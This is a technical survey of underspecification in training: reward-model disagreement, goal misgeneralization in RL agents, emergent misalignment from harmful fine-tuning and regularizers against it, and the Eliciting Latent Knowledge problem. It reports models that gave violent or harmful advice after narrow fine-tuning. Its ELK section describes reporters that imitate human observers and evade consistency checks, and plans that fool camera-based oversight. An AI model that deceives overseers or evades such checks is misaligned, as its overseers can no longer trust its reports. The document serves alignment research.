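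Training another model against reward models magnifies the differences between them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, by pretraining five networks from different seeds and fine-tuning each five times. On one summarization task, the largest reward models agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They then generated 16 candidate answers to each prompt and had each reward model choose the best. On summarization and on helpful dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, at every size. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more. When a language model was trained with reinforcement learning to earn high reward from one of the reward models, the reward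 models agreed even less about its answers.

Combining five reward models gave better results than relying on one, but all five shared some errors. Summaries were too short when the summarizer was trained for factual consistency and too long when it was trained for quality, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. As with the pixelated images, changing the seed reveals only the errors that vary from run to run.

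*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten identically configured reward models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Part of this spread may be harmless. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to one prompt, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), where x is the prompt. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to that prompt therefore changes neither the loss nor the ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented such shifts with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards towards zero. Their comparison of chosen answers is also stronger evidence than a comparison of raw scores, since adding a constant cannot change which answer wins.

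### Agents trained on correct reward

In reinforcement learning, underspecification can leave an agent competent at the wrong task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the dangers but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

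In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal that called for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training. This differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly. The distinction matters because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do far more damage than one that has stopped working.

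To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path is under two mixtures, one of agents that each pursue some goal and one of policies with no goal. They define goal misgeneralization as low reward on a path that is more probable under the first mixture. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed for a policy that walked to the goal's former location, and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments, and the range of possible goals is difficult to choose.

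They name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn abilities that carry over to new situations.
2. Some proxy goal correlates with the intended goal in training but comes apart from it in the new environment.

Without the first condition, the agent tends to memorize sequences of moves that fail elsewhere. The second condition is necessary because a policy with high training reward must be pursuing something that correlates with the intended goal. Even when both conditions hold, the agent could still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues think almost every real problem meets both, so the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect an agent to favour proxies that are simpler or that it achieves more often during training.

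A game with keys and chests illustrates the last point. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels contained twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

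A single agent can learn more than one wrong generalization from the same correct reward. The training method used in these experiments combines an actor that chooses moves with a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor seemed to follow a different proxy, "move right". When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

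Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it much more often in test levels. An agent that always ran to the end would have missed the reward in at most 2% of training levels, lowering its average reward by at most 0.2 out of 10. That small difference was enough to change the agent's behaviour here, but it may not be enough elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which proposes regret-based training as a remedy, proves that approximately maximizing expected reward can still produce a proxy goal if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are sufficiently rare.

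The kind of variety matters as well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they then moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. They also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, but the agent continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner was still a good way to find cheese nearby.

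Their second maze experiment removed location as a clue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. The reward in the training levels did not favour colour over shape, so whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer meant "yellow things" or "lines".

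### Goals that survive visible penalties and instructions

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the concept beyond reinforcement learning. By their definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if it could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

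One of their examples arose by accident in an agent that another team had built. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which it did not know at the start. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training it sometimes had an expert partner that took the correct route, and it learned to follow that partner. Shah and colleagues then supplied an "anti-expert" that took a wrong route. The agent followed this partner too and kept losing reward, scoring far below an agent that moved at random.

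The agent could see these penalties because its inputs included its past reward, but at test time rewards no longer changed its weights. During training the partner had always been right, so the agent never had the chance to learn that penalties were a reason to stop following it. When Shah and colleagues instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

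Another agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields, which was enough information to avoid this mistake, but it could do well in short games without using that information. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step games.

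The same pattern can appear without any change to a model's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues about arithmetic. Each involved an expression with exactly two unknown variables, and the model was shown asking for their values before giving the result. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question first". Gopher made the mistake even though the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known.

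Outside simple environments, it can be hard to establish that the training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues consider InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It might have learned to be informative in all cases because training contained few harmful questions. But the people who judged its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice, in which case the cause would be wrong feedback. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples give little information about how often it happens.

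### The same mistake on every seed

The original CoinRun levels left the goal underspecified, even though Langosco and colleagues found the behaviour in each of their experiments consistent across several training seeds. This consistency resembles a structural failure, in which D'Amour and colleagues expect identically trained models to share their defects. But an agent that looked for the coin would also have found it at the right-hand end of those levels and earned full reward. The inductive bias of the network and training algorithm therefore determined which goal the agent learned, and the result was the same each time.

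Retraining the two-feature model from (0, 0) a thousand times would likewise give the even split every time. Differences between seeds can therefore reveal underspecification, but a pipeline may be underspecified even when every seed gives the same result. D'Amour and colleagues themselves call their test conservative. A developer who sees the same behaviour in every run knows that it is reproducible, but not whether it follows the intended rule.

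Larger experiments can also reveal variation that doesn't show up with a few seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line. They had noticed that shrinking the images for the original agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time, which could have biased the choice towards gems. After they corrected this, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many agents went for it, while others, trained identically except for the seed, went for the gem.

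The way the agents receive colour seems to explain this. Each image is given to them as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green grid would tend to choose a green line later, while one that used the red grid would not. Agents' preferences between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variance in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The apparent general preference for colour over shape was therefore partly an arbitrary choice between the red and green grids.

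Some outcomes were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. A check with five or ten seeds would almost certainly have missed it, and a developer who can afford only one large training run can't compare seeds at all.

The preference for colour does not hold for every agent either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained to reach a single object in a different maze generally gave more weight to its shape than to its colour. A single score per object, fitted for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. The agents in this analysis had never had to choose between objects in training, so the objective had not constrained which they would choose.

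Training history explained much of the pattern. Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some preference for the first goal's features, even when the second goal lacked them, and reversing the order could significantly change the final preferences. The paper predicts such results with a method called latent policy gradients. The method replaces the network with a small set of variables that determine preferences, and simulates how training on each goal would change them. The predictions were accurate even for types of training sequence not used to fit the method. However, these agents had to distinguish only a few shapes and colours, and many more features might matter for a language model.

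## Penalties on complexity and on change during fine-tuning

A developer can add a generic regularizer without knowing which unwanted rules the model might learn. Training then minimizes L(θ) + λ·R(θ), where L(θ) is the loss for weights θ and R(θ) measures something such as the size of the weights. When λ is very small, R only ranks the solutions that fit the data equally well. A larger λ also makes the model fit the data less closely. A penalty can therefore reduce unwanted behaviour on new inputs either by selecting a different rule or by weakening whatever the model learns.

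The two-feature model shows the difference. Suppose someone fine-tunes an assistant to give bad advice about medicine but wants its other advice to stay good. Researchers use tasks like this because any spread to other topics is easy to see. Let x1 be 1 if the question is about medicine and x2 be 1 if it asks for advice, and let an output of 1 mean bad advice. Every training question has x1 = x2 = 1 and label 1. On a cooking question, where x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, the model outputs w2. Gradient descent from zero gives weights (½, ½), so the output is 1 on medicine and ½ on cooking. A squared-weight penalty with λ = 2 lowers these outputs to ½ and ¼. The penalty halves the bad behavior on cooking questions, but it also halves how much of the medical task the model learns. The cooking output is half the medical output for every λ.

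### What each penalty prefers

Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each training step updates the weights θ by θ ← (1 − ηλ)·θ − η·∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Every weight shrinks slightly toward zero unless the loss gradient offsets the shrinkage. Zero is a strange target for fine-tuning, because the penalty shrinks the weights the model learned earlier along with the changes fine-tuning makes to them.

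Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a hard restriction instead of a penalty. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only an update, W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and α sets the scale. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, a full update has 25 million adjustable parameters and a rank-1 update (r = 1) has 10,000. A rank-1 update computes one number from the input, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the layer's output. To change only answers about medicine, that number must be close to zero on every other question. The restriction doesn't favour this over a number that is large on all requests for advice.

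Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, gradient descent from zero with learning rate η covers a share 1 − (1 − ηh)^T of the distance to the minimum in T steps. Training to convergence with a squared-weight penalty of strength λ covers a share h/(h + λ). Both methods favour the directions that reduce the loss fastest. In the two-feature model, both weights rise together, so stopping early again leaves the cooking output at half the medical output.

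The KL penalty acts on outputs instead of weights. If π(y|x) is the model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually the model before fine-tuning, the penalty is

D = Σ π(y|x)·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

summed over answers and averaged over prompts. In reinforcement learning with reward r and penalty strength β, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Two answers with equal reward therefore keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. This is a sensible way to break ties if the reference model behaved well, but the formula holds prompt by prompt and only for the prompts on which training computes the penalty.

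In the two-feature model, the effect of the penalty depends heavily on that choice of prompts. Suppose the model's outputs are bell-shaped distributions of fixed width and the reference weights are zero. On medical questions, the KL penalty is then proportional to (w1 + w2)², so it lowers the sum of the weights but doesn't affect how that sum is divided between them. On cooking questions, it is proportional to w2², so the narrow solution (1, 0) becomes the minimum. But by computing the penalty on cooking questions, the developer adds a requirement that behaviour there stay the same, which is not in the medical examples.

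### The simplest rule may not be the intended one

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules when more complex ones fit equally well. Goldblum and colleagues found signs of it even in language models with random weights. This bias helps when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the training data. In the medical example, the intended rule is "give bad advice if the question is about medicine, and good advice otherwise", but "give bad advice" is shorter, and a model can fit the training data without learning the exception.

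Some evidence suggests that large models share this preference. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding by Soligo and colleagues that becoming broadly misaligned takes smaller weight changes than becoming misaligned in one domain, and that broad misalignment is the more stable solution. If so, a penalty on the size of the weight change would favour the broad rule.

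What counts as simple here depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features of four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Artificially strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and weakening one in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal. The web documents most closely linked to these features were about villains and domination. For a model that already has such a feature, strengthening it may be an easy way to fit examples of bad medical advice.

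Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against describing this as a switch to an evil persona. Using each model's activations from before fine-tuning, they measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to it tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such trend. The same content also produced 52.5% less broad misalignment, on average, when it was written as code instead of advice. The two accounts disagree about the mechanism, but in both, the spread depends on representations that existed before fine-tuning.

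### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. Their 6,000 training examples, which Kaczér and colleagues reuse, were filtered so that no comment or variable name hints at security. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect, as Giordani (2025) summarizes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*.

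Most later work has kept the original measurement. The fine-tuned model answers eight open-ended questions many times, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Kaczér and colleagues asked each of the eight questions in three formats and found that Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time. The rate rose to 4% after training on insecure code and to 20–26% after training on bad legal, medical or security advice.

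The phenomenon suits this section's question because the training loss doesn't include the general questions. But it is less robust than the first reports suggested, and several studies from 2026 affect how far to trust comparisons between methods.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding items from the training domain. They scored each change as a fraction of the largest possible worsening, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral's score may partly reflect damage to the model, which lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests. Qwen's score may be near zero partly because the low-rank updates changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Averaged over the eight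 models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's original questions, but discrimination rose noticeably on the larger test.

The effect is also inconsistent across seeds, as Schreiber and Goldstein found, and harmless data can produce it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences and got misaligned answers in 5.9% of coherent responses, about the rate that Kaczér and colleagues saw after training on insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some broad misalignment after training on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum, though the most downvoted ones caused more. So a misalignment rate of a few per cent may have little to do with harmful content in the training data.

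A related finding, that a few good examples can lastingly repair a misaligned model, has weakened. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on bad financial advice and then on good. Forty good examples seemed to repair the model and protect it against a second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment itself. It is reasonable to conclude that emergent misalignment is real in some models with some data, and that small differences between training methods mean little unless they persist across seeds and larger sets of questions.

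### Learning and spread on the same line

To know whether a penalty selects a narrower rule, researchers need to compare models that have learned the training task equally well. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for two behaviours, unsafe advice and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families, on examples from a single domain such as medicine. A judge model then measured how often each model showed the behaviour in that domain and in others, such as cooking or DIY.

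The two rates followed an approximately straight line after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + b·Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate in the training domain, p_out is the rate in another domain, and a and b are the intercept and slope. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 2.3% becomes −2, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each of the 14 domain pairs in the main analysis, ten for unsafe advice and four for sycophancy, a single line fitted to the results for all five models explained at least about 90% of the variance (R² ≥ 0.9).

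The slope determines how far the behaviour spreads for a given amount of learning. If the unwanted behaviour starts at 2.3% in both domains and training raises it to 84% in the training domain, that is an increase of three units on the probit scale. With a slope of 0.63, the rate in the other domain rises by 1.89 units, to about 46%, compared with only about 19% with a slope of 0.37.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training, the amount of data or the strength of either regularizer mostly moved models along the same line. In Qwen2.5-14B trained on medical advice, slopes for low-rank updates of rank 1 to 256 differed from the slope for full fine-tuning by at most 0.13 in any of five other domains. Across weight-decay settings from 0 to 0.1, the largest difference was also 0.13. These choices reduced spread mainly by reducing learning, much as the squared-weight penalty did in the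 two-feature model.

The evidence on low rank is stronger than the evidence on weight decay, because a rank-1 update is a severe restriction and the decay that Mukherjee and colleagues tried was very mild. Their standard run had 2,048 examples in batches of 16, or 128 steps. With a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, weight decay as usually implemented shrinks the weights by at most 0.013% over the run, or by about 1.3% if the learning rate is a hundred times higher. Much stronger decay might behave differently, but it would also erase some of what the model learned before fine-tuning.

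The linear relationship is approximate and varies between models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, and a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points. The slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

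The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge's scoring instructions. Of the same 547,156 answers, 25.4% were classed as unsafe under the main instructions and 4.3% under Betley's. The slopes were similar under both, so they are a better basis for comparing methods than the absolute rates.

### Learning schedules

Another way to look for a narrower solution is to vary the path that training takes. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which set how the step size changes during training. Some lowered it smoothly, some reset it at intervals and some cycled it up and down. If any schedule had led to a narrow solution, one run should have had both a lower training loss and a clearly better alignment score on general questions than another.

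On the 24 original test prompts, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100, but it shrank to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 on 320 prompts designed to reveal harmful behaviour. The largest advantage is the most favourable of many comparisons between pairs of runs, so chance alone would make it greater than zero. Training loss predicted the alignment scores well, with a correlation of 0.84 on the 320 prompts. None of the schedules gave clearly better alignment at an equal or lower loss.

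All of these runs used one model and one dataset, so the result does not rule out a schedule that works. It fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that narrow solutions exist but require larger changes to the weights. Nothing in gradient descent favours the larger change when a smaller one fits the data, whatever the schedule. The abstract of *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports a compatible pattern, in which misalignment spreads more readily when the model has learned the target behaviour more reliably.

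### Updating only the late layers

Mukherjee and colleagues did change the slope by updating only three consecutive layers at a time. Layers are the stacked stages through which a language model processes its input, and these five models have 28 to 64 of them. For unsafe advice, updating the last three layers gave a lower slope than updating the first three in all ten pairs of domains. From medicine to DIY advice, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three and 0.63 for the first three. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last layers also gave lower slopes than training the whole model, by a median of 0.28.

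Because a lower slope can come with a higher intercept, Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pairs of runs whose rates in the training domain differed by at most two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers gave less unsafe advice outside that domain in 63% of cases, with a median difference of 2 points. Where both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training domain, these figures rose to 94% and 28 points. The benefit therefore appears mainly when models have learned the behaviour well, which is when a developer most needs it.

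For sycophancy, early and late layers gave nearly the same line, and rates in other domains were about as high as in the training domain. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that models may not treat the new domains as different in this case.

Restricting updates to later layers also reduces useful spread. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, updating later layers led to less improvement on other kinds of text and other languages for a given improvement on the trained task. The developer therefore still has to decide whether a skill or behaviour should transfer, and choose early layers if it should or late layers if it should stay local. Nobody has explained why depth matters, and adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations at different layers, without training, did not reproduce the pattern.

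### What the KL penalty adds

Unlike Mukherjee and colleagues, Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty. They computed it on the fine-tuning data, with the original model as the reference. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to general questions, without → with KL penalty | Misaligned answers in the training domain, without → with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
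| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty cut broad misalignment by around 90% in every row, but it also cut learning of the intended bad behaviour by between 31% and 62%. The probit line can roughly separate the two effects. For medical advice, a line through the original model and the model trained without a penalty predicts about 12% misaligned general answers at the KL model's level of learning. The actual figure was 1.6%, so the penalty seems to have done more than weaken learning. For security advice, the same calculation predicts 3% and the actual figure was 2%, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion. These comparisons are uncertain because each line is based on only two points and each figure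 comes from a single run.

The medical result is better than the two-feature model would suggest for a penalty computed only on training inputs, possibly because the penalty covers every word of an answer. It may discourage changes of tone or attitude that the training loss hardly requires, and these changes may be the ones that carry over to other topics.

Closeness to the old model is still a crude substitute for good behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues trained the same model on algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings, a harmless task that requires very unusual answers. Accuracy reached 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 0% to 1% with the KL penalty. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer at all. The effect of a penalty also depends on what it compares. Penalising the distance between the two models'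 internal activations left broad misalignment almost unchanged. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that misalignment spreads again after a little further training without the KL penalty. The KL penalty did worst in a comparison across nine setups, which a later section describes.

### Penalizing the right property

Weight size, rank and distance from the old model are poor proxies for bad behaviour outside this domain, so a penalty on something closer to that behaviour could work better. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested this by penalizing a few internal features that control the misbehaviour.

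They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity down into many separate features, showed which features had changed most. They kept the features that could both make the original model misbehave when strengthened and repair the misaligned model when reversed, and ended up with 20. Then they restarted the fine-tuning from the original model with an extra penalty:

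R = Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activity in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text. For features whose activity falls during misalignment, the sign of the difference is reversed. The penalty is zero unless a feature's activity moves in the harmful direction.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the features from the financial task in six other domains, including legal advice and code with vulnerabilities. At one penalty strength, broad misalignment fell by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. This trade-off was better than with a KL penalty. Penalizing random features did not work, so the benefit came from the choice of features rather than from simply adding a penalty.

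A penalty on the right internal quantity can work without any new training inputs, as the penalty on w2 alone did in the two-feature model. This supports the reply, with two reservations. The first is that the penalty can become less effective as training continues. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even at high penalty strengths. Their tests indicate that the model had begun to use other features in the same layer or earlier ones. Adding those features to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

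The other reservation is that the developer has to learn what to penalize from an earlier failure. Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed a model that had already gone wrong and a set of prompts that exposed it. Their features carried over to new domains, but a "misalignment direction" that Li and colleagues extracted from the activations of a model trained on insecure code did not. When they removed it from the same base model trained on bad medical advice instead, that model became more misaligned. A penalty built from one known failure could therefore miss another or make it worse.

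## Can a penalty select honest answers?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu could penalize the right features because they already had a model whose bad answers were obvious. But some unwanted rules never produce an answer that looks bad. For example, if a model learns to give whatever answer people would find correct, it makes only mistakes that people miss. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether training could still select honest answers over convincing ones. They build the report around a thought experiment about a diamond.

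### A vault and two reporters

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by running machinery that people don't know how to run. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake can lead to the same footage as a plan that protects it, and the actions are often too complicated for people to follow.

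The predictor probably has to represent the swap internally to predict the footage correctly. In this sense it "knows" about the swap, though Christiano and colleagues admit they have no formal definition of knowledge. They suggest training a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training questions come from situations that people fully understand, for example because a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

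Two different reporters answer all these questions correctly. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted footage and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a perfect fake has replaced the diamond, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

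The two-feature model shows why more labels of the same kind don't help. Let x1 be 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and x2 be 1 if a person watching would think so. Every example that people label correctly has x1 = x2. An undetected theft, with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, would separate the two rules, but a person would label it 1, which is the human simulator's answer. The added example (1, 0) worked in the original model only because the designer knew its correct label.

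Errors in the labels therefore favour the human simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, then every agent that performs optimally in all situations imitates the evaluator, including the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues also consider better labels. Someone could operate the vault to fool an observer, then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws and the operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated this observer would be penalized. But a reporter that imitated an observer who checks all hundred flaws would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

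AI assistants might extend what people understand, but gradient descent may find useful structure with less compute than any process that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second system could easily take far more compute to train. Even if people adopted the most predictive model available, as in imitative generalization, that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. The Alignment Research Center suspects, in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), that better data will not be enough and that the loss probably needs a term that depends on the model's internal structure.

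### Penalties, and reporters that get around them

Since both reporters fit the labels perfectly, an objective of the form L + λR selects whichever has the lower penalty R. Christiano and colleagues test each proposed penalty by trying to describe a possible world in which the objective selects the human simulator or some other dishonest reporter. To keep these worlds concrete, they assume that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables may be nothing like the human ones. For instance, they might describe the contents of each point in space, with no variables for diamonds or robbers.

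**Complexity.** A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator over the human simulator, but this could reverse as the predictor grows. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which stays the same size. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, but that dictionary can grow with the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dictionary is always 0.1% as long as the predictor's description and that the human model takes a billion bits. The penalty then favours the direct translator until the predictor's description passes a trillion bits, and the human simulator after that. Simplicity bias in the network would have the same effect.

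A penalty on computation time might favor a translator over a human simulator. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, so the translator might just look up the answer, while the simulator has to reason its way to a human conclusion. This advantage disappears if the predictor has, say, 10 trillion variables and almost any answer requires combining many of them. The simulator's reasoning could also be easy on all the training questions. Adding very hard questions might not help, because neither could answer a question that depended on breaking an encrypted message. Still, Christiano and colleagues think this penalty is more promising than attempts to improve the labels. They can't rule out a clever set of questions on which translation is much faster.

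**Dependence on what the human would see.** The predictor computes the predicted footage last. A direct translator can stop earlier, at the variables that describe the diamond, so the objective could penalize a reporter for using results from late in the computation. The counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and who will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor has enough information to establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or the human belief in it is certain can therefore stop earlier than a direct translator, and receives a smaller penalty.

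**Compatibility with other predictors.** A reporter that translates one predictor's internal state gives gibberish when attached to another predictor, but a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs footage. Training could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors, but a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of countless atoms obeying a few laws would.

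**Inconsistency.** People can also compare a reporter's answers across situations. Suppose two plans involve nearly the same actions and footage, but tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering in that case and denies it in the other may be a human simulator. To avoid a penalty for this, a dishonest reporter would have to find a story that also fits many other situations, and honest translation might take less computation. Christiano and colleagues doubt that it would, because the reporter only has to pass the checks that people can apply. The difficulty of passing those checks depends mostly on the human model, so with a large enough predictor, honest translation could still be harder. They call this argument "very far from watertight".

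**Sensitivity to the predictor's internal state.** If two worlds produce identical footage, a human simulator gives the same answers in both, but a direct translator can tell them apart. Several people therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's activations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could get this reward by using the activations as a random seed to pick one of the many worlds that fit the footage, then describing that world. Its answers would vary a great deal but have no connection to what happened.

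### The 2022 prizes

The Alignment Research Center invited proposals in January and February 2022. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, but it had to survive every counterexample already published, so that defeating it would require a new assumption about the world. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It also published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries.

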